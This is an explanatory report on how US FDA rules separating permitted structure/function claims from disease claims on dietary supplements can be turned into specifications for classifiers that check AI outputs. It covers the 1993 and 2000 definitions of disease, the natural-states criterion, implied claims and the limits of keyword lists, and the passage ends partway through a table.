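# Turning Vague Legal Content Rules into Classifier Specifications for AI Outputs, with Dietary Supplement Claims as the Case Study

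## The legal line between supporting health and treating disease, and what a classifier needs to apply it

Dietary supplements are vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids and similar products taken by mouth to add to the diet. In the United States, a seller may claim on the label, without permission, that a supplement supports the normal working of the body, but may not claim that it treats or prevents a disease without prior review. Donovan, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective*, advise nutrition companies that "helps support heart health" is an acceptable way to describe a benefit and "prevents cardiovascular disease" is not. Congress made this distinction in 1994, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for supplement labels, has been trying to define it precisely ever since.

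A language model can write either phrase, so a company that wants its AI system to write only the permitted kind needs a way to tell them apart. This is usually a second program that checks the model's output, and someone has to put the legal distinction into a form that program can use.

The line exists for safety. In the preamble to *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), the FDA warned that people who believe an unproven disease claim may treat a serious illness themselves, put off cancer screening, or combine the product with a prescription medicine that interacts with it. Senator Dick Durbin, who is sponsoring a bill to create a federal register of supplements, says the market has grown from 4,000 products in 1994, when Congress acted, to roughly 100,000, according to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026).

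### Two ways of being a drug

American law defines a drug largely by what its seller intends it for, and the seller's claims count as evidence of that intention. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, clause (B) of the drug definition covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". Clause (C) covers articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the ...". A new drug must be proven safe and effective before anyone may sell it, so supplement sellers have a strong reason to avoid claims that would bring their products under either clause.

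Before 1994, a claim about bodily function passed as an ordinary food claim only if the effect came from a food-like property of the product, such as its nutritive value. A herbal extract sold to help people relax did not meet that test, so it could count as a drug under clause (C). The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) added a sentence to the drug definition. Under it, a supplement that carries a truthful and not misleading statement of certain permitted kinds "is not a drug under clause (C) solely because" of that statement.

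Congress wrote no such exemption from clause (B), so a supplement labeled as a treatment for a disease is still an unapproved drug. The only exception is for claims that the FDA authorizes in advance under a separate, older process.

The main permitted claim is the structure/function claim, which describes how an ingredient affects or maintains a normal structure or function of the body. The FDA's *Structure/Function Claims* gives "fiber maintains bowel regularity" as an example. DSHEA also permits statements about general well-being and about diseases caused by a nutrient deficiency. For example, a seller may connect vitamin C with scurvy if the label also discloses how common scurvy is in the United States.

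A seller can't learn from any of this how to recognize a disease claim. The FDA proposed a regulation to address that in 1998 and received over 235,000 submissions, many of them form letters and the great majority hostile. The final version took effect in February 2000. It defines disease and lists ten criteria for deciding when a statement claims an effect on a disease.

### What the seller owes in return

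A structure/function claim needs no approval, but the seller must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading before making it. The seller must also notify the FDA no later than 30 days after first marketing the product with the claim. The notice contains the text of the claim, the names of the ingredient and the product, and a signed certification that the evidence exists.

The FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling* explains that the agency usually sends a "courtesy letter" if it objects to a notice and generally sends nothing if it does not. It posts the notices in public dockets, separating the claims that drew a letter from those that did not. This sorting is a poor source of reference labels, which are the labels treated as correct when training or testing a classifier. The FDA may object for reasons unrelated to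 disease, for instance because the product is not a supplement, and it warns that neither a reply nor the lack of one settles whether the product meets other legal requirements.

The last condition is a disclaimer, placed next to the claim or linked to it by a symbol such as an asterisk. It must state that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that "This product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease." The FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005) forbids any change to the wording and requires boldface type at least one-sixteenth of an inch high. The disclaimer does not make a disease claim permissible, because the absence of a disease claim is a separate condition.

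The regulation requires the disclaimer on each label panel that bears a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), dated December 11, the FDA said it would not enforce this each-panel requirement for product labels, which it had "rarely, if ever" enforced, and that it was likely to propose dropping it. The disclaimer must still be on the label and linked to every claim. The letter did not amend the regulation, and in May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), the industry's leading trade association, was still petitioning for an amendment and for a declaration that would stop private lawsuits over disclaimer placement. A specification that copies the same-panel instruction from the 2005 guide would follow the regulation but be stricter than the FDA's current enforcement.

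### Three claims about calcium

The calcium statements below illustrate the categories. The first two are the FDA's own examples. The third is a clear example of a claim to affect a named disease, a type that the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) describes.

| Statement on a supplement | Category | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Calcium builds strong bones" | Structure/function claim | Evidence, notice within 30 days, disclaimer |
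| "Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis" | Health claim | FDA authorization before use |
| "Calcium treats osteoporosis" | Disease claim | Approval of the product as a drug |

A reader can tell the first statement from the other two by its wording, because only the other two mention a disease. Telling the second from the third is harder. Legally, a health claim links a food substance to a disease or health-related condition. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which uses the same calcium example, notes that health claims can resemble, or even overlap with, claims that would make a product a drug. Reducing the risk of a disease is close to preventing it. The calcium statement is lawful partly because its wording is cautious and partly because the FDA has authorized a claim on that subject, after finding what the regulations call "significant scientific agreement" on the evidence.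 The same sentence about an obscure herb would not have that authorization.

So a classifier cannot sort these claims by language alone. It needs the current lists of authorized health claims and of "qualified" ones, which rest on weaker evidence and which the FDA tolerates if they include wording about how weak that evidence is. It also needs to know the product, because makers of conventional foods may put structure/function claims on their packages without notifying the FDA or adding a disclaimer. A missing disclaimer is therefore a problem on a bottle of calcium tablets but not on a carton of milk.

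### Which category, and whether it is true

Whether a statement is a disease claim and whether it is true are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The statute keeps unreviewed disease claims off supplement labels even when they are true. Some people who commented on the FDA's proposal suggested dropping the categories and requiring only that claims be truthful and not misleading. The FDA replied that Congress had already decided otherwise.

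A claim can also be of a permitted kind but lack adequate evidence. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (2009) gives the example of a supplement labeled "promotes weight loss". The manufacturer has a properly controlled trial in which a botanical extract slightly raised people's metabolism over 24 hours. The trial did not measure weight, and no research shows that such a brief rise leads to weight loss. The FDA treats the statement as one of the permitted kinds but concludes that the evidence for it is probably inadequate. The U.S. Code's *Misbranded food* treats a food as misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular", whatever category the claim falls in.

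The DSHEA exemption protects only truthful statements, so a claim's category and its truth both matter legally, but judging them takes different information. A reviewer can usually judge the category from the claim's words, their context and the FDA's lists. Judging the truth requires knowing the trials, the dose and the people studied. In another of the FDA's examples, good studies of elderly patients with memory problems give little support to claims for a product that parents are to buy for schoolchildren. A classifier built to detect disease claims should therefore pass "promotes weight loss", even if the claim is unsupported. If the company also wants to stop unsupported claims, it needs a second check with access to evidence. If a single label covers both category and truth, a disease claim may get through because it sounds medically sensible.

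Outside the label, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has primary responsibility for supplement advertising. It looks at whether the evidence supports the claim. Often a claim both promises to treat a disease and lacks enough evidence. NutraIngredients reported that in the first half of 2026 the FTC sued the marketing company Amare Global for allegedly misrepresenting that its supplements could treat or cure conditions such as depression, anxiety and ADHD.

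### The parts of a classifier

An output classifier is a program that reads what an AI system has written and assigns it a label, such as "disease claim" or "permitted". Its input is the text plus any context the builder supplies, such as the user's question or the product's name. The specification is the written set of rules for choosing a label, including definitions, tests, exceptions and examples. Some classifiers learn the specification indirectly, from many outputs that people have labeled according to it. In a policy-prompted classifier, a language model receives the specification as text each time it classifies an output.

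Many classifiers first give each AI output a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores favoring the label "disease claim". The builder picks a threshold, and any output whose score reaches it gets the label. The system then blocks the labeled output, rewrites it, or sends it to a person for review.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "calcium builds strong bones" scores 0.05, "calcium treats osteoporosis" scores 0.98, and "calcium helps keep bones from thinning with age" scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the sentence about thinning bones, and with a threshold of 0.7, it allows the sentence. One of these results is an error. Blocking the sentence is over-blocking if the rule permits it, and allowing it is under-blocking if the rule prohibits it. The builder can't determine which error it is from the score, because that depends on whether the sentence is a disease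 claim. Informed readers could disagree about this, since the sentence could be read as describing an ordinary part of aging or as describing osteoporosis in lay terms. Someone has to decide which reading the rule adopts, because moving the threshold doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle such cases in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave the answer to whoever judges the case later. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, so an officer only has to measure how fast the driver was going. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, so someone must also decide what speed was reasonable.

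Supplement law has both rules and standards. The 30-day notice and the one-sixteenth-inch type are rules. The boundary between structure/function claims and disease claims is mostly a standard with examples. The FDA concedes that it "may not be possible always to draw a bright line", and the context of the statement decides. The evidence requirement is no more exact, since the agency has no set formula for the number or type of studies a seller needs. In *No more chasing squirrels*, a report from an industry conference, Sherman (2026) described a landscape with "few bright-line legal rules".

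A legal standard works tolerably well when a person with authority applies it afterwards. An FDA reviewer can read the whole label, take a month over it, write to the firm and read the reply. A classifier processes the text once and must immediately decide whether to allow or block it, whereas the FDA can stay silent without deciding. Whoever writes the specification must therefore decide in advance much of what a regulator or court would decide later.

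A written standard is still useful when the classifier is a capable language model. If the model is instructed to block anything that a reasonable consumer would take as a promise to treat disease, it will return an answer for every case. But it will fill in the details of the standard from its training, and nobody responsible for the line has chosen those details or can inspect them beforehand. This is a reason to write down more of the standard, though not as crude rules. A filter that blocked every output containing "diagnose", "treat", "cure" or "prevent" would be predictable, but it would also block the disclaimer that the law requires.

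Even a precisely drafted rule can be disputed. The each-panel provision seems firm, but the Council for Responsible Nutrition contends that sellers who print the disclaimer once have complied with it all along. The provision says the disclaimer must "appear" on each panel, and the Council argues in its petition that "appear" means to become visible or noticeable, so an asterisk on the front makes the disclaimer appear there even though its text is on the back. The Council is a trade association and has an obvious interest in that reading. In its 2025 letter, the FDA treated the same words as a real requirement that it was choosing not to enforce. The specification for a classifier that checks labels for compliance would need to pick one of these readings and record whether the classifier tests for what the regulation requires or for what the FDA currently enforces.

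## What counts as a disease

"Calcium helps keep bones from thinning with age" is a disease claim only if thinning bones count as a disease. Many supplement claims raise the same question, because diseases are disturbances of the body's structure or function, and a seller can describe almost any treatment without naming an illness. The FDA first identifies the claims that concern disease, and the remaining claims about the body may count as structure/function claims. If the agency widens its definition of disease, some permitted claims become prohibited, and narrowing it has the opposite effect.

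### The 1993 definition and the attempt to replace it

The FDA wrote the current definition of disease in 1993 for health claims on food. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines a disease as "damage to an organ, part, structure, or system of the body" that stops it from functioning properly, or "a state of health leading to such dysfunctioning". The agency gives cardiovascular disease as an example of damage and hypertension as an example of a state that leads to dysfunction. Illnesses caused by a lack of an essential nutrient, such as scurvy, don't count.

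In April 1998 the FDA proposed a much broader definition. A disease would be any "deviation from, impairment of, or interruption of" normal structure or function anywhere in the body, provided that it was "manifested by a characteristic set of one or more signs or symptoms". Laboratory measurements such as raised blood sugar would count as signs. The agency objected to the word "damage" in the 1993 text because readers could take it to mean only serious or long-term illness and exclude conditions such as headaches.

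Supplement companies and individual consumers, who sent most of the 235,000 submissions, thought the new text covered trivial abnormalities. One commenter said that wrinkles and gray hair would qualify as diseases. The FDA replied that many objectors had overlooked the requirement of characteristic signs or symptoms. That only partly answers the objection, since a single sign was enough and a wrinkle is plainly visible. The agency had also classed presbyopia, the age-related loss of focusing ability, as a disease in its proposal, so the fear was plausible. Objectors added that Congress must have known of the 1993 definition when it passed DSHEA a year later, and must have meant the FDA to use it.

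Most health professionals and patient groups who commented wanted the broader 1998 text because doctors can't currently point to physical damage in depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or the early stages of diabetes. Under a strict reading of "damage", a seller could argue that a supplement for schizophrenia had nothing to do with disease. One major medical association wanted the 1998 text to go further and include states of health that lead to a deviation.

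The FDA reopened the question of what counts as a disease in July 1999 and held a public meeting that August. A pharmaceutical trade group suggested a workshop to reach a consensus, but the FDA thought consensus unlikely because people disagreed so strongly. Another commenter wanted no definition, only a common-sense ban on claims that refer to specific diseases. The FDA replied that this ban would still rely on the word "disease", and that the disagreement over the word was evidence that it had no common-sense meaning.

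In January 2000 the agency returned to the 1993 text. It reasoned that Congress had wanted more claims to reach consumers without prior review, which favored the narrower definition. In response to fears that this would leave patients exposed, it interpreted the failure of an organ or system to function properly as indirect evidence of damage. Psychiatric illness and migraine therefore count as diseases. So does tension headache, which the FDA said in the same document "meets the definition of a disease". Within the previous two years, the agency had read the same text as possibly excluding headaches.

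The interpretation appears in the preamble, the long explanation that accompanied the regulation, and not in the regulation itself. A policy-prompted classifier given only the codified definition will lack the interpretation that makes depression count as a disease. A capable model will probably call depression a disease anyway, but it will be relying on its training rather than the specification.

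### The claims that changed category

The FDA treated each of these claims or conditions differently in the proposal and the final rule.

| Claim or condition | April 1998 proposal | January 2000 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hot flashes | Disease | Not a disease |
| Premenstrual syndrome | Disease | Common, mild symptoms are not a disease |
| Presbyopia | Disease | Not a disease |
| Decreased sexual function with age | Disease | Not a disease, if the claim is clearly limited to aging |
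| "Alleviates constipation" | Disease claim | Permitted for "occasional" constipation |
| "Laxative" | Disease claim | Permitted if the labeling excludes chronic constipation |
| "Helps maintain a healthy cholesterol level" | Permitted | Permitted for levels "already within the normal range" |
| "Inhibits platelet aggregation" | Permitted | Disease claim |

Most of these changes favored sellers. In *FDA Releases Final Rule, Relaxes Scope Of Structure/Function Supplement Claims*, Harrison told the industry that it had won a "limited victory" because of the narrower definition of disease.

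The definition explains only part of the shift. The FDA conceded that opinions may differ on whether occasional constipation is a disease, but noted that travel and changes of diet can cause it, and decided that calling it a disease would not fit the intent of DSHEA. This was a policy choice that nobody could have derived from the words "damage to an organ". The FDA became stricter about claims on platelet aggregation, the clumping of blood cells that helps form clots, after commenters warned that consumers could take such a claim to mean "prevents heart attack". The agency agreed because several approved drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes by inhibiting that clumping. It changed the cholesterol wording because many people use "healthy cholesterol" to mean one beneficial kind. Partly as a result, the FDA expected the final rule, although more permissive, to force more relabeling than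 the proposal would have.

What people regard as a disease also changes over time. Congress wrote clause (C) of the drug definition partly to reach obesity products, because obesity did not then count as a disease. By 2000 the FDA held that obesity is a disease and that being overweight is not. A seller may therefore offer a supplement for use in a weight loss plan but not for obesity. A specification that relies on a list of diseases should include the list's date.

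### Conditions that come with a stage of life

Hot flashes, premenstrual symptoms and presbyopia changed category under a separate criterion, one of the ten the FDA uses to identify disease claims. It concerns natural states and processes, such as aging, menopause and the menstrual cycle. These are not diseases, but conditions associated with them may be.

In 1998 the FDA had proposed to treat such a condition as a disease if consumers or health professionals would recognize it as abnormal. Commenters objected that hot flashes are too common to be abnormal. The FDA asked whether it should instead consider how severe the consequences would be without effective treatment, and many commenters rejected that as well. Two suggested asking whether the condition had a "pathological" cause. The FDA found this circular because the dictionary it used defined "pathological" as caused by or involving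 disease.

The final regulation combines frequency and harm. A claim to affect an abnormal condition associated with a natural state is a disease claim "if the abnormal condition is uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm". The regulation contains no number. In the preamble the FDA said that it would "ordinarily" consider a condition common if more than half of the people going through the stage have it. In its 2002 compliance guide the FDA dropped "ordinarily" and defined an uncommon condition as one that affects fewer than half. (A condition that affected exactly half would be neither common under the preamble nor uncommon under the guide, though no survey is precise enough for this to matter.)

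Under this criterion, a condition counts as a disease unless at least half of the people in the stage have it and it can't cause significant or permanent harm. The FDA wrote that frequency alone is not enough to separate diseases from other conditions, but the word "or" in the criterion makes rarity alone enough. An uncommon condition of aging therefore counts as a disease even if it is harmless.

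Hot flashes pass the test because the FDA accepted that they are common in menopause and do no lasting harm, although it gave no figure for *p*. Mild memory loss associated with aging also passes, but Alzheimer's disease and other senile dementias do not. Noncystic acne passes because it is common in adolescence and does no significant or permanent harm if untreated. Cystic acne fails both criteria because it is rare and can leave severe physical and psychological scars. Severe depression associated with the menstrual cycle also fails both because it is rarer than mild mood changes and cramps and can cause significant harm without effective treatment.

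The calcium sentence is probably a disease claim by the same reasoning. The FDA lists osteoporosis among the harmful conditions of aging. It also treats "maintain normal bone density in post-menopausal women" as a disease claim, because women characteristically develop osteoporosis after menopause.

Benign prostatic hypertrophy, a noncancerous enlargement of the prostate that can obstruct the flow of urine, is harder to classify. Some commenters argued that any condition affecting more than half the population is normal, and gave this one as an example. The FDA did not accept that threshold or set another. It denied that the condition is a consequence of aging, comparing it with diabetes and heart disease, which are also more common in older men. Young (2000), who was counsel to the American Herbal Products Association, a trade group, replied in *Pregnancy-Related Structure/Function Claims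 Could Disrupt FDA's New Structure/Function Regulation* that the National Institute on Aging says it is a consequence of aging.

Elsewhere in the preamble, the FDA came close to conceding the commenters' point. It classed "helps to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50 years old" as a disease claim because the average man of that age has diminishing flow, "in most cases due to BPH" (an enlarged prostate). This does not show that BPH affects more than half of such men. If just over half have diminishing flow, and BPH causes just over half of those cases, the share is only a little over a quarter. The FDA did not need the number, because it said that claims to treat BPH would be disease claims even if aging did cause it, since a man who goes without effective treatment can suffer significant or permanent harm.

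### The dispute over pregnancy

The FDA had also counted pregnancy among the natural states and listed ordinary morning sickness and leg swelling as conditions sellers could mention. Toxemia and hyperemesis gravidarum, a severe form of vomiting, remained diseases. According to Young, nobody in the industry had asked for this.

The consumer group Public Citizen protested within weeks. In its *Letter Regarding Regulations on Dietary Supplements* (2000), Sidney Wolfe and Godfrey Oakley asked the FDA to classify both conditions as diseases. They argued that pregnancy doesn't belong with adolescence and aging, because a healthy woman can avoid pregnancy but not the other two. This is not very persuasive, since a process can be natural without being unavoidable.

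Their point about swelling is stronger. Swelling can be an early symptom of pre-eclampsia, which endangers mother and child if doctors miss it. The FDA had addressed a similar worry about constipation by requiring labeling that excludes the chronic kind. But a pregnant woman may be unable to tell ordinary swelling from the dangerous kind, so a qualifying word on the label would help her less.

Wolfe and Oakley worried most about the fetus. They recalled thalidomide, which doctors had given for morning sickness and which caused severe birth defects, and noted that DSHEA does not let the FDA demand the studies that would reveal such effects in a supplement. The natural-states test can't cover this danger because it is based on what the condition may do if untreated, not on what the product may do to the fetus. Calling morning sickness a disease would have kept the claim off the label, but would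 not have made the product safer or taken it off the market.

On February 9, two days after the rule took effect, the FDA (2000) advised manufacturers not to make any pregnancy claims based on it. Margaret Dotzel, an FDA official, said in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA Backpedals on Supplements for Pregnancy Conditions*, "We are not changing our position, we are initiating a process." The FDA began the process with a notice, *Safety Issues Associated With Dietary Supplement Use During Pregnancy* (2000), which called a public meeting for March 30. In the notice, the FDA reported receiving five letters, three from doctors, one from a law professor and one from a citizens' group. It observed that the letters were mainly about safety, whereas its rule distinguished disease claims from other claims. It asked whether hazards to pregnant women and fetuses should be treated differently from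 hazards to other users and, if so, "on what basis under DSHEA?" In a submission for the meeting, the March of Dimes, a charity concerned with birth defects, urged the FDA not to allow claims about either condition.

The preamble permits the claim "relieves ordinary morning sickness", but the February advice is that sellers should not use it. The FDA's 2002 guide gives aging, menopause and the menstrual cycle as examples of natural states, but none from pregnancy. Whether a classifier allows or blocks the claim will depend on which document its specification follows.

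### What the one-half figure settles

With a numerical cut-off, reviewers can use a survey to decide whether hot flashes are common instead of arguing about whether they are "abnormal." Two reviewers who accept the same survey will agree on the answer.

Reviewers must first agree on what to count. Acne is common in adolescence and cystic acne is rare, so the result depends on whether a reviewer treats them as one condition or two. Dividing conditions more finely makes more of them uncommon, so more of them count as diseases. The result also depends on which age group is counted. Everyone is aging, and presbyopia is much more common at 65 than at 25, but the FDA does not say at what age to measure it.

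Someone also has to decide whether the test applies. The FDA permitted claims about nighttime leg cramps, which usually begin in middle life or later, reasoning that they do not meet the definition of disease. It did not ask how many older people have them. If it had classified the cramps as a condition of aging, it would have had to ask, and a figure below one-half would have led it to reject the claims.

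The harm criterion has no numeric threshold, and it overrides the frequency criterion. The preamble refers to serious conditions, "particularly where effective treatment is available". In its 2002 guide, the FDA made the availability of treatment part of the definition of harm. Read literally, the guide would not count an untreatable condition as harmful, however much damage it did. Few reviewers would apply it that way, but a classifier that follows its instructions closely might.

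A claim that passes the tests for both frequency and harm is still a disease claim if it meets any one of the other nine criteria. Harrison proposed "helps alleviate occasional joint pain associated with aging" as a claim that the FDA's reasoning should allow, since the agency permits claims about muscle pain after exercise. But the FDA regards joint pain as a characteristic symptom of arthritis, even though occasional joint pain may well be common and harmless in later life. Harrison warned that companies using the claim might receive a letter from the agency.

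## How a claim can imply a disease without naming one

A label that offers relief from occasional joint pain makes a disease claim without mentioning arthritis, because the regulation covers implied claims as well as express ones. Its criteria, apart from the one on natural states, range from naming a disease to printing a picture of a heart on the box.

The FDA describes an implied claim as one in which the seller doesn't name the disease but mentions features from which a reader can infer it. The agency's examples include "relieves crushing chest pain" for angina or a heart attack, "relief of bronchospasm" for asthma, and "prevents the spread of neoplastic cells" for cancer. It considers the difference between implied and express claims "a semantic one" in many cases.

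### Named diseases and characteristic symptoms

Under the first criterion, a statement is a disease claim if it claims an effect on a specific disease or class of diseases. "Protective against the development of cancer" is a disease claim. "Helps promote urinary tract health" is not, because it mentions a body system but no particular abnormality. A label may also name a disease without making a disease claim, for example by citing the National Cancer Institute. But the FDA would object to "According to the National Cancer Institute, ingredient X protects smokers' lungs", because the rest of the sentence connects the product with cancer.

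The second criterion covers claims, in scientific or everyday language, to affect the "characteristic signs or symptoms" of a disease, and a single symptom can be enough. In 1998 the FDA proposed asking whether consumers or health professionals would recognize a symptom as characteristic of the disease. Commenters asked what proportion would have to recognize it and whether sellers would need to run surveys. The agency dropped this test from the final rule and told sellers to consult medical texts instead.

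"Reduces joint pain" is a disease claim under this criterion, but "helps support cartilage and joint function" is permitted because it concerns normal function. "Improves absentmindedness" is harder to classify. A medical commenter and a former member of the commission that advised on supplement labels both thought it could be read as a claim to treat Alzheimer's disease. The FDA permitted it because absentmindedness is less serious than the memory loss typical of Alzheimer's patients, and because most absentminded people have no disease.

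Commenters had made a similar argument about joint pain, which can come from too much exercise. The FDA responded by citing a medical manual that calls joint tenderness the most sensitive physical sign of rheumatoid arthritis. But sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who have the sign, whereas the argument about absentmindedness relied on the share of people with the sign who have the disease.

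The two figures can be far apart. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, 9 of those 10 have a certain symptom, and another 191 people have the symptom for other reasons. The symptom is 90% sensitive, but only 4.5% of the people who have it (9 of 200) have the disease. The regulation does not define "characteristic", so a reviewer could use either figure. A reviewer who looked only at sensitivity might prohibit the absentmindedness claim too, since forgetfulness is very common in Alzheimer's disease. The only remaining reason to allow the claim would then be the FDA's other one, that the symptom is mild.

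### Cholesterol and the customer's starting point

"Lowers cholesterol" is a disease claim, and "helps to maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range" is not. Many commenters thought this distinction was arbitrary. A trade association asked, "What is a healthy cholesterol level, but a lower cholesterol level?" Two other commenters observed that rewording the claim doesn't change what the product does.

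The FDA replied that a high cholesterol level is a sign of disease but a normal level is not, and that the body needs cholesterol to build cell membranes, insulate nerves, and make steroid hormones and bile. The biology is sound, but it only partly answers the objection, because the agency also conceded that many people think of cholesterol solely in connection with heart disease.

Whether a maintenance claim implies a disease can depend on the customer's starting health. The word "already" limits the cholesterol claim to people whose cholesterol is normal, so the product has nothing to treat. For the same reason, "maintains healthy lung function" is permitted but "maintains healthy lungs in smokers" is not. Smokers are at risk of particular lung diseases, so keeping their lungs healthy means preventing those diseases. A few claims, such as "maintaining a tumor-free state", use the language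 of maintenance but can only refer to disease.

The FDA holds that "lowers cholesterol" implies a disease, even when the claim is qualified. Some commenters wanted to allow it for people whose levels were not abnormal, but the FDA refused. It also rejected "promotes cholesterol clearance", which a heart disease organization had suggested as more accurate than "maintains healthy cholesterol". A few commenters pointed to an earlier advisory letter in which the agency had allowed cholesterol-lowering claims that mentioned a healthy diet. The FDA answered that it was free to change its position.

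It is less clear whether other measurements need the same careful wording. In the 2000 preamble, the FDA accepted a claim to "help maintain a healthy blood sugar level" that did not say the level was already normal. In its 2002 guide, the FDA wrote more generally that claims of this type are acceptable if they make "absolutely clear" that they refer to something already normal. A specification based on the guide might block the blood sugar claim that the preamble allows.

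### Names, ingredients, citations and pictures

The fourth criterion covers five ways of suggesting a disease through the product or its packaging. The first is the product's name. Under the FDA's principles, a name should not contain a disease's name or a recognizable part of it. This rules out "CarpalHealth" because of carpal tunnel syndrome, although "carpal" only refers to the wrist. A name also should not contain a word such as "cure", "treat", "correct" or "prevent", which rules out "CircuCure".

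The first principle is hard to apply consistently. The FDA gave "Cardiohealth" as an acceptable name in its proposal, yet "cardio" is as recognizable a part of "cardiovascular disease" as "carpal" is of "carpal tunnel syndrome". The agency also accepts "HeartTabs" if the label adds a claim such as "to maintain healthy circulation". It could treat the same name as a claim about heart disease if the label makes no other claim.

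"Soothing Sleep" complies with both principles, but the FDA could still consider it a claim to treat insomnia. A seller can avoid this by making clear that the product is only for occasional sleeplessness, which is not a characteristic symptom of a disease. The category therefore depends on how often the problem occurs. Likewise, a permitted claim may mention "occasional heartburn", but "recurrent" or "persistent" heartburn can be a sign of serious illness.

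When a label doesn't say how often a symptom occurs, whether the claim implies a disease depends on the symptom. Unqualified "relief of heartburn" is a disease claim, and so is "helps you fall asleep if you have difficulty falling asleep", unless the context limits it. "Improves absentmindedness" is permitted unless the context links it to a disease. A classifier that receives one sentence without the surrounding label therefore needs a default for each kind of symptom.

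A product's formulation can also imply a disease. Listing an ingredient is a disease claim if the FDA has regulated the ingredient mainly as a drug and consumers know it well as a treatment, as with aspirin, the heart drug digoxin and the purported cancer remedy laetrile. Few dietary ingredients meet this test. One commenter said 45 percent of drugs come from plants, but the agency replied that consumers know nearly all of these drugs by a brand or generic name, not the plant's name. The regulation exempts ingredients that companies sold as foods or supplements before anyone developed them as drugs, and that therefore still qualify as dietary supplements.

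Whether a citation implies a disease claim depends more on its placement than its wording. A leaflet's bibliography may list a scientific article with a disease in its title if the article supports the product's stated claim. The same title on the bottle or box is a disease claim, and bold or oversized type can make it one elsewhere. If the article has no reasonable relation to the stated claim, citing it is a disease claim even when the seller blacks out the disease's name, because the FDA sees no other purpose in including it.

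A separate provision covers the word "disease." The sentence "A good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease" is acceptable. Removing "A good diet" turns it into a disease claim, because the reader will think the product prevents disease.

Pictures of healthy organs are usually permitted, but pictures of diseased ones are not. The heart symbol is usually an implied disease claim because people widely associate it with preventing heart disease. Even a healthy electrocardiogram tracing is an implied disease claim, since most consumers can't tell it from an unhealthy one. A classifier that reads only text will miss all of these claims.

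### Claims that borrow a drug's purpose

Four more criteria concern comparisons or connections with medical treatment. One covers claims that a product belongs to a class intended for disease. "Antibiotic", "antidepressant" and "vaccine" are such classes, while "tonic" and "energizer" are not. "Appetite suppressant" is permitted unless the context implies obesity.

The FDA has not always classified these terms the same way. In 1998 it listed "diuretic" among the classes that imply a disease, but in its 2002 guide it accepted "diuretic that relieves temporary water-weight gain". The guide also allows "anti-inflammatory" in a suitable context. In 2000 the agency had ruled against that word in a claim about the stomach and intestines, because it is strongly associated with serious diseases there, but had accepted "antispasmodic".

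Another criterion covers claims that a supplement can substitute for a therapy. "Herbal Prozac" implies a treatment for depression, and a claim of fewer side effects than a drug for a disease implies that the supplement treats that disease. A seller may compare a supplement with a drug that is not used for a disease. "Use as part of your weight loss plan" is also permitted, because it names no drug or therapy.

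A claim that a supplement adds to a therapy is a disease claim if the therapy is for a disease. The accepted blood sugar claim becomes a disease claim if the seller adds "when taking insulin". People who take insulin have diabetes, and the added words imply that the supplement has the same purpose as the drug. One commenter argued that the supplement would only provide nutritional support alongside the treatment. The FDA agreed that supplements can be useful in this way, but held that linking the support to a particular drug implies a role in treating the disease.

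The last of these criteria covers claims about the side effects of treatment. A seller may claim that a product "helps maintain intestinal flora" but not that it "helps individuals using antibiotics to maintain normal intestinal flora." Some antibiotics let harmful bacteria overgrow in the gut, and the second claim implies that the product prevents this. The criterion applies only when the side effect is itself a disease, so a seller may say that a product makes up for a nutrient that a drug depletes. The antibiotic claim and the nutrient claim both mention a drug, so a classifier can't decide from that mention alone.

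### The immune system and viruses

A claim that a product has a role in the body's response to disease, or to something that transmits disease, is also a disease claim. The FDA permits "supports the immune system" and prohibits "supports the body's antiviral capabilities". Some commenters saw no significant difference between the two and wanted to allow both, while others wanted to prohibit both because a reader could take "supports the immune system" to mean that the product treats HIV.

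The FDA said the difference between an antiviral claim and an immune-support claim was "one of specificity". Viruses cause a specific class of diseases, including colds, hepatitis and HIV infection. The immune system also has other functions, such as disposing of aging red blood cells, so a general claim to support it does not refer to any particular disease.

"Supports the body's ability to resist infection" and "promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease" are both disease claims, even though the first is broader than the antiviral claim and the second is broader still, so specificity alone can't be the test. The FDA explained in its 2002 guide that the immune system has both ordinary and disease-fighting roles, whereas resisting infection is only a disease-fighting role. A reviewer can therefore ask instead whether the function in the claim has any role besides fighting disease.

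That question gives the FDA's answer for both claims, but the permitted one depends on a technicality, since few people who buy a product for their immune system are likely to be thinking of old red blood cells. The surrounding words can also rule out a reading unrelated to disease. "Dietary support during the cold and flu season" does not mention the immune system or any treatment, but the FDA classed it as a disease claim because it implies preventing colds and flu or easing their symptoms.

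The audience may also matter. eCFR's *Health claims*, the current text of a regulation that dates from 1993, lists "zinc and immune function in the elderly" among the health claims the FDA has not authorized. The entry concerns the older system for linking nutrients with diseases, and Congress added structure/function claims in 1994. The entry is still a reason to have a person review "zinc supports immune function in older adults," even though each part of the sentence looks harmless.

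### Why a keyword list fails

One commenter proposed replacing most of the criteria with lists of verbs. Sellers would avoid "diagnose", "prevent", "treat", "cure" and "mitigate" and would be free to use "stimulate", "maintain", "support", "regulate" and "promote". The FDA replied that a seller could then discuss any disease by choosing other verbs, so "relieves arthritis pain" and "eliminates the risk of cancer" would both be lawful.

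The FDA's own examples show the same verbs on both sides of the line.

| Verb | Permitted | Disease claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "Supports the immune system" | "Supports the body's antiviral capabilities" |
| Maintain | "Maintains healthy lung function" | "Maintains healthy lungs in smokers" |
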